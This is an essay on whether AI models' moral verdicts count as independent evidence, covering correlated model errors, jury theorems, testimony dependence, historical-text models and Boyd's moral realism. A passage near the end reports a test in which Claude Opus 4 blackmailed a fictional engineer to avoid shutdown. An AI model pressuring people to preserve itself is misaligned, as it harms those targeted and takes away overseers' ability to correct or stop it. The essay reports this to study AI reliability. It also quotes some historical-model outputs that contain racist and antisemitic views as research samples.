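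Even the format of a question can change a model's moral judgment. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which examines dilemmas about driverless cars whose brakes fail, concludes that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. To address this problem, Sauter and Schirmer asked about each dilemma 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the possible answers, and averaged the results. Averaging makes the measurement more stable, but a person who asks a model for advice usually asks only once.

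### Insight, noise or training

If two students both get a question right, they may both have known the answer, but if they make the same strange error, one probably copied from the other. Similarly, when language models share people's moral judgments, including a preference for omissions over actions that many philosophers consider a bias, the simplest explanation is that they learned them from the human writing they were trained on.

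Models' moral judgments differ from people's, so they are not plain copies, but this doesn't show that models have an independent source of moral evidence. A bad translation of a witness's statement also differs from the original, without being testimony from a second witness.

Some of the differences look like noise. A rating that changes with the format of the question, or stays the same when "shame" becomes "shave," reflects how the model processes text and is not evidence about morality. Other differences look like effects of training. Companies want chatbots to be cautious, agreeable and unlikely to encourage drastic action, which would explain a tendency to recommend inaction. It might also explain why models rate whistleblowers favorably, although Wu and Dreher say their data don't establish the cause.

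The best candidates for insight are cases where models seem less selfish or less partial than people. The models in Cheung's study recommended more altruism, and most models in Sauter and Schirmer's study seem to have given less weight to family than to overall benefits. If Street is right that natural selection made us favor our relatives regardless of the moral truth, a model that favored relatives less might be correcting a human error.

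However, these studies compare models with the average survey respondent, and a model's answers can differ from the average by matching a minority's view. The models' answers about strangers may be right, but philosophers and religious teachers have recommended impartial concern for strangers for more than two thousand years, and the models were trained on a great deal of their writing. A developer who wanted a fair-minded assistant would also have rewarded impartial answers.

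People's approval of a model's answers doesn't show that its moral reasoning is good either. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Americans rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, so we would expect this result whether or not the reasoning was good.

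A model's moral judgment would be more convincing evidence of insight if neither the text it learned from nor its training had favored that judgment, if the model kept making it however people worded the question, and if the model could support it with reasons people could check. None of these studies set out to find such a judgment.

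## Whether an AI's agreement with humans counts as new evidence

Someone who thinks it is wrong to read a partner's private messages might ask a chatbot and get the same answer. Whether this should make the person more confident depends on where the answer came from. If it only reflects what other people have written, the person may have learned something about other people's opinions, but humans collectively have no more evidence than before, so treating the answer as separate evidence would count those opinions twice.

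### What a copy is worth

Two reports are evidentially independent when, like the accusations against Smith, they are linked only by the truth of the matter. At the opposite extreme, a second report adds nothing to the first when, given the first, it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If H is the claim, X is the first report in its favor and Y is the second, the condition is:

P(Y | X and H) = P(Y | X and not H)

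Suppose a friend's moral judgments are right 80 percent of the time, and we think an act is as likely to be wrong as not. We then ask her, and she judges it wrong. She is four times as likely to give that judgment if the act is wrong as if it isn't, so the odds that it is wrong rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

We then consult an AI that copies her judgments, and it also answers "wrong". It would have given that answer whether or not she was mistaken, so the probability that the act is wrong stays at 0.8. If we treated the AI as an independent judge who is right 80 percent of the time, we would multiply the odds by four again and get 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The chance of a mistake would seem to fall from 20 percent to 6 percent, although we had learned nothing more about the act.

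A copy can still help somebody who hasn't heard the original. Suppose the AI repeats our friend's verdict 90 percent of the time and reverses it the other 10 percent. If the act is wrong, the AI will say so with probability (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.74. If we hear only the AI's verdict that the act is wrong, we should be 74 percent confident in it. Hearing the same verdict from our friend afterwards would raise this to 80 percent, but if we had heard from her first, the AI's verdict would not have changed our confidence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, compares hearing from the original source second to getting an original document when you already have a photocopy.

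This AI is right 74 percent of the time, so it would do fairly well on a test of moral accuracy, though no one has such a test. But a good score would not show that the AI adds anything to what our friend already told us.

### The majority of 101 judges

A language model learns from many people, so it could be more accurate than any of them. If 101 people judge independently and are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, and so will an AI that reports the majority's verdict. If the chatbot's answer about private messages summarized many independent judgments, the person who asked might have good reason to trust it more than their own judgment.

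Somebody who already had all 101 verdicts would learn nothing from the AI's verdict, which only summarizes them. They could judge better from the individual votes, because the AI's verdict would be the same whether the vote was 51 to 50 or 61 to 40. At 51 to 50, the votes nearly cancel out, and the odds that the majority is right are only 3 to 2. At 61 to 40, the odds are about 5,000 to 1.

These figures all depend on the judges being independent. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a group is worth when its members tend to make the same errors:

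effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 judges count as only about 10 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

The formula is only a rough guide to majority votes, but the loss of accuracy is large. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of 1,000 independent judges would almost never be wrong, while the majority of 9 would be wrong about 27 percent of the time. Even a slight tendency to make the same moral mistakes, perhaps from a shared religion or similar schooling, could therefore remove most of the advantage of learning from a large population.

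### Gurus, exam cheats and chickens

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in human testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but once we know his opinion, theirs give us no further reason to accept it.

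Goldman calls someone a non-discriminating reflector of another person, such as a guru, if they are just as likely to adopt that person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Such a follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion, even if they adopt only 40 percent of the guru's opinions.

He describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second person may have reached it independently, as when two eyewitnesses see the same event. Or the second person may have listened to the first person's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed, and agreed only after answering them.

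Many philosophers accept that another opinion should change our view only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already considered. Adam Elga called this "completely uncontroversial." Thomas Kelly, who disagrees with Elga about how to respond to disagreement, wrote in 2010 that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

Jennifer Lackey challenged this view in 2013. If Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after checking her work or making sure that she is good at logic, his agreement gives us some further reason to trust the answer. If he would have copied anything, his agreement is worthless, but Lackey thinks his irrationality explains this, so we don't need a special rule about dependence.

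Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex by how it struts, and Dawn by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the millions judge that a chicken is male and Dawn judges that it is female, we should think male and female equally likely. The millions haven't copied each other, but anyone who knew their method could have predicted all their verdicts from the first one. Barnett concludes that agreement is weaker evidence the more confidently we could have expected it. This is a good answer to Lackey, because irrationality can't explain why the millions' verdicts together count no more than Dawn's.

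In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle more directly. He argues that it isn't true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that this matters for how we should treat rumors. He has a point about real rumors, since people may repeat the plausible ones and drop the rest, which would make a rumor that has survived many tellings somewhat more credible. But people who do this are more likely to repeat a rumor if it is true, so they don't fit Goldman's definition of a non-discriminating reflector. It is harder to say how many real followers do fit it.

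Suppose an AI starts from our friend's verdict, never changes a correct one, and has an even chance of correcting a mistaken one. If it agrees with her, the odds that she is right double from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. This is higher than the 0.8 we would get if the AI merely copied her, but lower than the 0.94 we would get from an independent judge.

Language models can do some checking of this kind. A model might point out that her argument depends on a false statistic, or that two of her judgments conflict. But if she is wrong about which facts matter morally, and nearly everyone whose writing the model learned from made the same mistake, the model would be much less likely to detect it. On that question, it would be close to a non-discriminating reflector.

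### Jurors who all read the same letter

A theorem that goes back to Condorcet in 1785 explains the success of the 101 judges. If voters are independent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four kinds of independence and explain that the kinds voters have depend on what influences them, such as evidence they have all seen.

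Imagine jurors who have to decide a case from a single letter. In 90 percent of such cases the letter is genuine and points to the right verdict, and in the rest it is a forgery that points to the wrong one. The jurors never speak to each other, and each interprets the letter correctly 70 percent of the time. A single juror will reach the right verdict in 66 percent of cases. A very large jury will almost always interpret the letter correctly, so it will be right in about 90 percent of cases. Adding another million jurors wouldn't help, because they can't tell when a letter is forged.

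In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2011), Dietrich and Spiekermann propose that we should expect votes to be independent only given all their common causes, not just given the truth. They argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that Condorcet's two assumptions, that jurors are independent and that they are usually right, are in tension. In the letter example, jurors are usually right over all cases, but they aren't independent because a forged letter misleads most of them together. They are independent if we consider only the cases with forged letters, but in those cases they are usually wrong.

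An AI that learns morality from text gets its evidence from human writing. A better model, or more models, might interpret that writing more accurately, but if most of it defended caste, an accurate summary would too.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers have tested whether using models from several companies solves part of this problem. They used questions with known answers, so they could tell when two models were both wrong.

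*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models became more similar as they became more capable, across many subjects.

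Some of this overlap may come from wrong answers that would fool people too. Whatever its cause, the overlap limits how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but voting couldn't identify which one.

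*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for correlated judges to nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent.

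Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on tasks of this kind, so people also shared errors, but less than the models did.

Choosing models from different companies helped surprisingly little. In Kohli's study, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlated errors may not mean many fewer shared mistakes. How often two models accept the same false claim also depends on how often each is wrong. When they read verdicts from the models' internal numbers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these pairs still accepted 8.9 percent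 of the false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family.

An average correlation between pairs can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and every model failed on 5.2 percent of them, so no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to those. That rate was more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted, although it came from only 17 problems.

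Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what these correlations mean in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students who never copied from each other will both do badly on the hardest exam questions. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess agreement.

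This is an important correction to the idea that models are copies of one another, but it matters less to someone deciding how far to trust their agreement. A hard question can cause every model to err at once, and a person who doesn't know which questions are hard can't allow for that. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only about 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the nine models' accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

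### Polling several models on a moral question

None of these tests concerned ethics, where nobody has an answer key. When Machidon and colleagues compared moral verdicts, three leading models agreed with one another on 91 percent of the items, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (88 percent). The models could agree because they share knowledge or because they share mistakes, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement.

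If moral errors are about as correlated as the errors in Kohli's study, nine models that all condemn an act should count as roughly two independent votes. The true number could be lower, since developers also train models in similar ways to avoid controversy, or higher, since companies disagree about some values. Even those two votes would only be evidence of human opinion, so someone who already knew that opinion in detail might learn nothing from them.

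Polling several models gives better evidence of what people think than asking one. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), a council of several models was better than any single model at predicting how people's verdicts on moral dilemmas would divide. Its predictions were good when people agreed, but when people were evenly split, they were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave one dominant verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. A person who consults several models because a question is controversial may therefore get a false impression of consensus.

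Gorbett and colleagues offer a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. They show a model two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37 percent of the claims that a pair of models both accepted were false. The contradictions alone could show that at least 11 percent were false.

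Researchers could do the same with "the doctor may kill the healthy man" and "the doctor may not kill the healthy man". Counting the pairs in which a model accepts both claims would expose models that answer "yes" to everything. Researchers would also have to count the pairs in which a model rejects both, to catch the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Neither count would reveal models that consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, as somebody who believes in caste would.

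### When AI judgments enter the training text

So far the influence has run from people to AI, but people also ask chatbots for moral advice and then write about what they think. Developers may train later models on that writing.

Suppose that 60 percent of writers condemn some practice, and an AI trained on their work condemns it too. A fifth of the writers who disagree then adopt the AI's verdict, so 68 percent now condemn the practice. If this happens twice more, each time with a new model trained on the latest writing, the figure rises to about 80 percent. The consensus looks much stronger, although nobody has learned anything about the practice.

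If the AI is wrong, even limited deference to it can make the majority wrong. When people are independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. But if more than one person in six adopts the AI's wrong answer, the majority will be wrong, because about 60 percent of the others are still right but they make up less than half of the whole group. A later model that learned the majority's view would then seem to confirm the first AI's answer.

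Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this kind of influence in forecasting, where answers can eventually be checked against what happened. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. An unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, but this applies to people as well.

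Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but this could be because they were moving toward the truth. After accounting for that, the remaining effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Unlike forecasters, people who ask for moral advice don't get feedback on who was right.

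The study also suggests that the models' errors may have come from human biases in the text they learned from. Before ChatGPT was released, people already tended to be too confident or too doubtful about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five subject areas.

Feedback is not always harmful. If a chatbot gives someone an argument against a practice, and the person accepts it only after looking for flaws and finding none, that person's agreement counts as some evidence, just as Chad's does when he checks Beth's work. Later readers would need to know which writers had done this. It would also help to separate out text written before people used chatbots, so that researchers could tell whether a model's verdict agrees with people who had never consulted a chatbot.

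### When the AI disagrees

We expect an AI trained on human judgments to agree with them, so on Barnett's account its agreement should tell us little. He mentions Katia Vavova's similar observation that the more surprising a dissenting opinion is, the more it matters. This suggests we could learn more from an AI's disagreement.

Whether an AI's disagreement gives us new evidence depends on why it disagrees. Suppose a friend who is right 80 percent of the time judges that an act is wrong, and we consult one of three AIs. The first copies her verdict but reverses it at random 10 percent of the time. The second checks her verdict, rejecting half of her mistakes but also 5 percent of her correct judgments. The third judges independently and is also right 80 percent of the time. The table shows the probability that our friend is right after each AI agrees or disagrees.

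| Kind of AI | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with random errors | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Checks her verdict | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Judges independently | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Disagreement from the AI that checks is strong evidence that she is wrong, because that AI disagrees much more often when she is, whereas disagreement from the AI that copies shows only that a random error occurred. An AI that always contradicted her would be equally useless, since we could predict its verdict from hers.

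Some of the disagreement between real models and people is noise, as the effects of question format showed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assigned blame differently when the same dilemma was told from another person's point of view, or when they had to explain their verdict before giving it rather than after, though neither change added any moral evidence. The verdicts changed most in borderline cases, where a person is most likely to want a second opinion.

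Other disagreement is more systematic. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies gave different weights to moral concerns, and that larger and more capable models departed further from the average American. The paper calls its results preliminary. We would expect this trend if more capable models were better at finding moral mistakes, but also if companies trained their most capable models more heavily toward particular values, such as honesty. The differences between companies' models give some support to the second explanation, since the models can't all be right where they conflict.

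A person can sometimes avoid deciding between these explanations by asking for the model's reasons. Suppose a doctor thinks it is right to withhold a diagnosis from a patient, and a model disagrees, citing research showing that patients who learned the truth coped better. If the research is sound, it counts against the doctor's view whether the model found it by careful checking or by chance, and the model's verdict adds little once she has read the research. But if the model replies that patients have a right to know even when the truth harms them, there may be no research to read, and she will have to consult her own moral judgment.

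## Whether an AI could observe moral facts for itself

Someone who never saw a room's thermometer can learn how warm the room was from a photograph of it, because the photograph would have looked different if the mercury had stood higher. But the photograph doesn't give a second reading to someone who has already read the thermometer, and if the thermometer was faulty, the photograph is misleading too.

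A language model that learns its moral verdicts from human writing may be in the same position. Suppose Boyd is right that the satisfaction of human needs influences what people call good. Then the misery of enslaved people helped cause others to condemn slavery in writing, and models learned from that writing. This chain of causes gives a model access to the moral facts about slavery, but its verdict isn't independent of the human judgments in that chain.

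A judgment can also be independent of human opinion without giving access to moral facts. If we toss a coin to decide whether an act is wrong, human opinion doesn't affect the result, but neither does anything about the act. So an AI can't show that it has moral evidence of its own just by disagreeing with us. It would need a connection to the moral facts that doesn't depend entirely on moral judgments people have already made.

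### What explains the model's verdict?

Harman asked what we have to assume to explain why somebody thinks burning a cat is wrong. We can ask the same about a model that gives the act the worst possible rating. Much of the explanation is that the model learned from text in which people condemn cruelty to animals, and that the raters who helped train it condemned cruelty too.

Studies of these models' internal representations fit this explanation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used simple classifiers to find how open models represent six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. The six representations overlapped but did not merge into a single detector of right and wrong. The pattern of overlap seemed to reflect the statistics of the training text. It did not show the grouping predicted by the psychological theory behind the six categories, but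 the test was too small to rule that grouping out. Yu and colleagues found similar distinctions, and point out that their models had no senses, body or social life to learn from.

We can explain why a model rates cruelty as wrong by pointing to the many condemnations of cruelty in its training text, without mentioning wrongness. But we can also ask why people wrote those condemnations. Sturgeon and Boyd would answer that cruelty's wrongness is part of the reason, so it also helps explain the model's rating. Harman would answer that psychology and upbringing explain what people wrote, so wrongness explains neither the condemnations nor the rating. The model's rating can't settle this dispute, because it reflects moral facts only to the extent that the human judgments behind it did.

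Models get mixed results on Sturgeon's own test. If the children had been doing nothing wrong, they might have been petting the cat, and a model with an accurate description of that scene would not have condemned them. But some models fail even here, as when GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed after "to shame him" became "to shave him". The opposite failure also occurs. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant.

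The accurate description also has to come from somebody who saw the children. If we attached a camera to the model, it would observe the fire directly, much as a passer-by does. But the step from seeing the fire to judging it wrong would still come from the model's training, as the passer-by's comes from her upbringing.

### A model that stops at 1930

On Boyd's account, an intuition is a trained judgment, only as reliable as the tradition that trained it. Researchers can't raise the same person twice in different traditions to see how much the tradition affects that person's intuitions, but they can come closer with a language model because they can choose its training data.

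In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. They trained it on English text from before 1931 and used questions and answers from reference works of the same period to teach it to chat (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a wife who takes a job although her husband earns enough for them both, and had each model complete them with a verdict and a reason. They collected 25 answers to each sentence and chose a typical one. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve sentences. For example, talkie called spanking children justifiable and interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage."

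The count of ten out of twelve exaggerates the difference between the models. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects and took four of the sentences from survey questions on which public opinion had moved especially far. Talkie gave answers on both sides about spanking and euthanasia. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers restricted it to answers that took one. The models also differ in size and later training, and no pair of models yet differs only in the date at which the training text ends.

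Talkie is also not a reliable record of what people thought in 1930. Its verdicts matched majority opinion in the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight questions, though some of those polls date from decades later. Most people in 1930 published nothing, and *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, warns that a model of old texts may not even model the minds of the people who wrote them.

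*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports an uglier case, from models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Two of these models continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock character of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and made up contradictory figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. The Galicia prompt had raised the subject, so the experiment shows that a prompt can draw out the prejudice, but not how often it appears unprompted.

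We would expect this on Boyd's account. The same training method produces a model that approves of interracial marriage or one that disapproves, depending largely on what people wrote in the training data. The two models answer equally fluently, and we can't tell from their answers alone which tradition was closer to the truth.

### Getting ahead of the sources

Inherited intuition would be more interesting if a model could use it to reach a moral conclusion that nobody in its sources had reached. People must have done this, since someone was the first to condemn slavery. Researchers build historical models partly to see whether they can rediscover ideas and inventions that came after their training text ends. There seems to be no comparable test for moral ideas yet, and it would be hard to run.

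Later knowledge can leak into a model trained on old texts, which makes it hard to test whether the model could discover moral facts for itself. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on books and other documents from 1700 to 1913. Scanned books often contain library stamps, catalog entries and modern editors' notes, which the researchers tried to remove. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents. They note that another model, talkie, could name the American president of 1936, so information from after its cutoff had leaked in. In a test of moral discovery, a few modern prefaces to slave narratives might be enough to supply the moral conclusion that the model was supposed to reach on its own.

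Old books also contain more moral opinions than we tend to remember. Plenty of writers before 1913 supported votes for women and some opposed eating meat, so a historical model that agreed with them would only be repeating a minority view. TypewriterLM was trained on about 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, and researchers would have to search them for earlier statements of any moral idea that seemed new.

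Historical models are also weak. On a standard set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM's basic version got 43 percent right and talkie's got 56 percent, compared with 77 percent for a small modern model. Some of that gap may reflect science that nobody knew when the models' sources were written. But if one of these models failed to reach moral conclusions beyond those in its sources, that might just be because it reasons badly.

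It would also be hard to recognize when an AI had succeeded. If a model trained on text from before 1846 predicted a planet beyond Uranus, we could check by looking for Neptune through a telescope. But if a model trained on text from a society that accepted slavery condemned the practice, we would call this a discovery because we already agree that slavery is wrong.

In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tried to have AI anticipate moral change. They trained Meta's Llama 3 models further on text from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The 18 resulting models stood in for people of those centuries. They described each model's values by 19 scores, calculated from its answers to thousands of moral questions. They then tested ways of training another AI as these values changed. One was to match each century's preferences in turn. Another was to extrapolate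 from recent changes and aim for where preferences seemed to be going.

In one task, the AI scored higher the more its values resembled those of later centuries. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best extrapolating method scored 29.5 and the best matching method 23.3. But with a simpler training method that needs no separate model of people's preferences, matching scored 31.7, the highest score overall, and extrapolating scored slightly lower. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that their stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

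Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any thirteenth-century text, so these stand-ins weren't free of later knowledge either. Further training on historical text can hide a model's modern origins without removing them. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), the output of models adjusted this way fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical writing.

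Even if the stand-ins were perfect, the task would reward an AI for predicting what people came to think, whether or not they were right. Qiu and colleagues say they made no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their scoring treats the later view as better. If slavery had spread and people had come to approve of it, an AI that predicted this would have scored well. Lenman's objection to Boyd about progress therefore applies here too.

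### What an AI could learn about evictions

Boyd's account offers a more promising route because it bases moral inquiry mainly on observation rather than intuition. An AI could study what people need and what happens to them when they don't get it.

Suppose a city lets an AI system analyze housing and hospital records for cases like that of the landlord who evicted a tenant the week she gave birth. The AI finds that newborns whose families lose their homes are twice as likely to need hospital treatment as similar babies whose landlords waited. If nobody knew this before, the AI has not repeated anyone's opinion. On Boyd's view, it has made a moral observation, because the health of babies is part of what goodness consists in.

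Boyd thought that advances in history and economics were likely to improve moral knowledge, because we would learn more about what people are capable of and how the things they need support each other. An AI that improved social science would therefore help ethics too, even if it wasn't answering a moral question.

An AI could also learn from conversation. Tenants might mention things that aren't in any record, such as having slept in a car or having been too ashamed to tell their parents. It might also learn by acting, with the control groups that Boyd's historical experiments lacked. An AI that helped to run a housing program could suggest choosing by lottery which families get an extra month of support, and then compare the results. Some experiments would clearly be wrong, such as taking away people's freedom in order to measure how much they need it.

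Unlike inherited intuition, evidence of this kind would be independent. The AI might be wrong because the records were bad or because evicted families were already poorer, but these errors differ from those people make when they adopt their neighbors' moral opinions. The evidence would therefore be a useful check on those opinions even if it were flawed.

However, somebody has to decide what to record. A society that considers certain castes impure may keep no figures on how far their women walk for water, so an AI would have none to analyze. If the AI asks the women, some may say they don't mind, because they grew up with the same beliefs as everybody else. Even in the study of newborns, people had judged that the newborns' health was worth measuring before the AI saw any data.

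### Sympathy, or a theory that does the same work

Most of us find out that a friend is unhappy without using records or questionnaires. Boyd counted introspection and sympathy, at least when they are reliable, among the ways of observing people, and an AI may have neither.

Boyd argued that sympathy helps us understand how well or badly things are going for other people, because it involves imagining ourselves in their situation. We also tend to feel some of their pleasure or distress, which makes us care. So someone who doesn't care about right and wrong is probably short of sympathy, and will therefore be worse at noticing what helps or harms people. Boyd described this as "somewhat akin to a perceptual deficit".

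He was answering the objection that moral facts, if they were ordinary natural facts, could not be so closely connected with reasons to act. He replied that the connection is a fact about human psychology, so it needn't hold for everyone. Other "cognizing systems" might judge moral facts perfectly well without sympathy, by relying on "a powerful tacit or explicit theory of human psychology". He suspected that some sociopaths and con artists already do this.

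Boyd wasn't writing about AI, but a language model fits his description better than anything that existed in 1988. To predict what people write, it has to predict what will embarrass, comfort or enrage them, so it must have learned something like a tacit theory of psychology. If Boyd is right, its lack of feeling would not by itself prevent it from recognizing human good and harm. It might even avoid some of the mistakes people make when they rely on sympathy. Most of us find it easier to imagine a neighbor's grief than that of a stranger on another continent, though the stranger's may be just as bad.

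Boyd claims only that such a system is possible. He doesn't say how accurate its theory would have to be, or how we could find out. When people and models disagreed about the motives of a physician who reported fraud, nobody knew which of them understood whistleblowers better. A model's theory also comes from the writing of people who learned through sympathy and introspection, so it may be excellent on grief, which many people have written about, but poor on needs that nobody has yet described.

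Understanding what people need is also different from caring about it. Boyd accepted that a nonhuman system could understand all the natural facts about goodness and still be indifferent to them when choosing what to do. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The model would almost certainly have classified blackmail as wrong if asked. Such a system could still be a source of evidence about what is good, since evidence can be accurate even if its source doesn't care about us. But a system that understands people without caring about them may have reasons to mislead us.

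Self-observation raises a different problem. If a chatbot outputs "I am lonely", we can explain this by the many lonely people whose writing it learned from, without assuming that it feels anything. Even if a future AI had needs and reported them accurately, Boyd's theory, which mentions only human needs, would have to be extended before these reports counted as moral observations.

### Would the finding about evictions be a moral finding?

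Suppose the AI's study of newborns holds up, and the AI adds that the landlord acted wrongly. A coherentist like Brink would say the study strengthens the case against the landlord, because it fits with what we believe about babies, housing and what people owe each other. The AI's verdict needs separate support. Brink would ask whether we have reason to believe that this AI judges such cases well. We have such reason when a person is informed and has no stake in the building. The AI is informed, but the company that trained it might have a stake, and we have little experience of when such systems go wrong.

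Brophy thinks coherence is also the right standard for training the AI. Developers already start with many conflicting human judgments, filter them, state principles, test the model and make corrections. This process looks much like wide reflective equilibrium. But in Constitutional AI, as Brophy describes it, the principles stay fixed. The model can interpret them flexibly, as the U.S. Supreme Court interprets the Constitution, but it can't amend them when they conflict with a firm judgment about a case. Brophy argues that developers should make the principles revisable and let findings from fields such as psychology count against both principles and judgments.

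This is a philosophical proposal, and Brophy reports no experiment showing that models trained this way would judge better. It also faces the isolation objection, because a model's judgments, principles and background theories may all come from the same body of text, so their agreement could result from double counting. Daniels required background theories to have some independent support, which new observations would help supply. If the study of newborns led developers to revise a principle about property, something outside the text would have influenced the result.

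A skeptic like Harman would accept the study but reject the AI's verdict that the landlord acted wrongly. The AI's report that more babies became ill is evidence of illness, because we can't explain the report without assuming that they did. But we can explain the verdict by assuming only that the AI had learned to respond to harm in this way. The skeptic would say the same of a human researcher.

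Other critics believe in moral facts and would trust the AI about welfare, but they deny that facts about welfare are themselves facts about goodness. A landlord who thinks owners may do what they like with their property can accept every number in the study, and even feel sorry about the babies, but still deny that their illness outweighs his rights. More hospital records wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

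Boyd would reply that there is no further fact to find, just as there is nothing more to being water than being H2O. If so, the AI has observed something bad whether or not the landlord admits it. But the AI didn't learn from the records that goodness consists in satisfying human needs. If it relies on that claim, it probably got it from human writing, and on this point it is reproducing a human view rather than observing a moral fact for itself.

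An AI could test part of Boyd's theory, his claim that human goods form a single cluster. Researchers could use AI to compare far more communities than any historian could study, and look for ways of living that combine close friendships with personal freedom. If they found none, that would count against him. If they found that health, friendship and freedom support each other, that would confirm something important about human beings, but a landlord could still ask why he should put those goods before his property.
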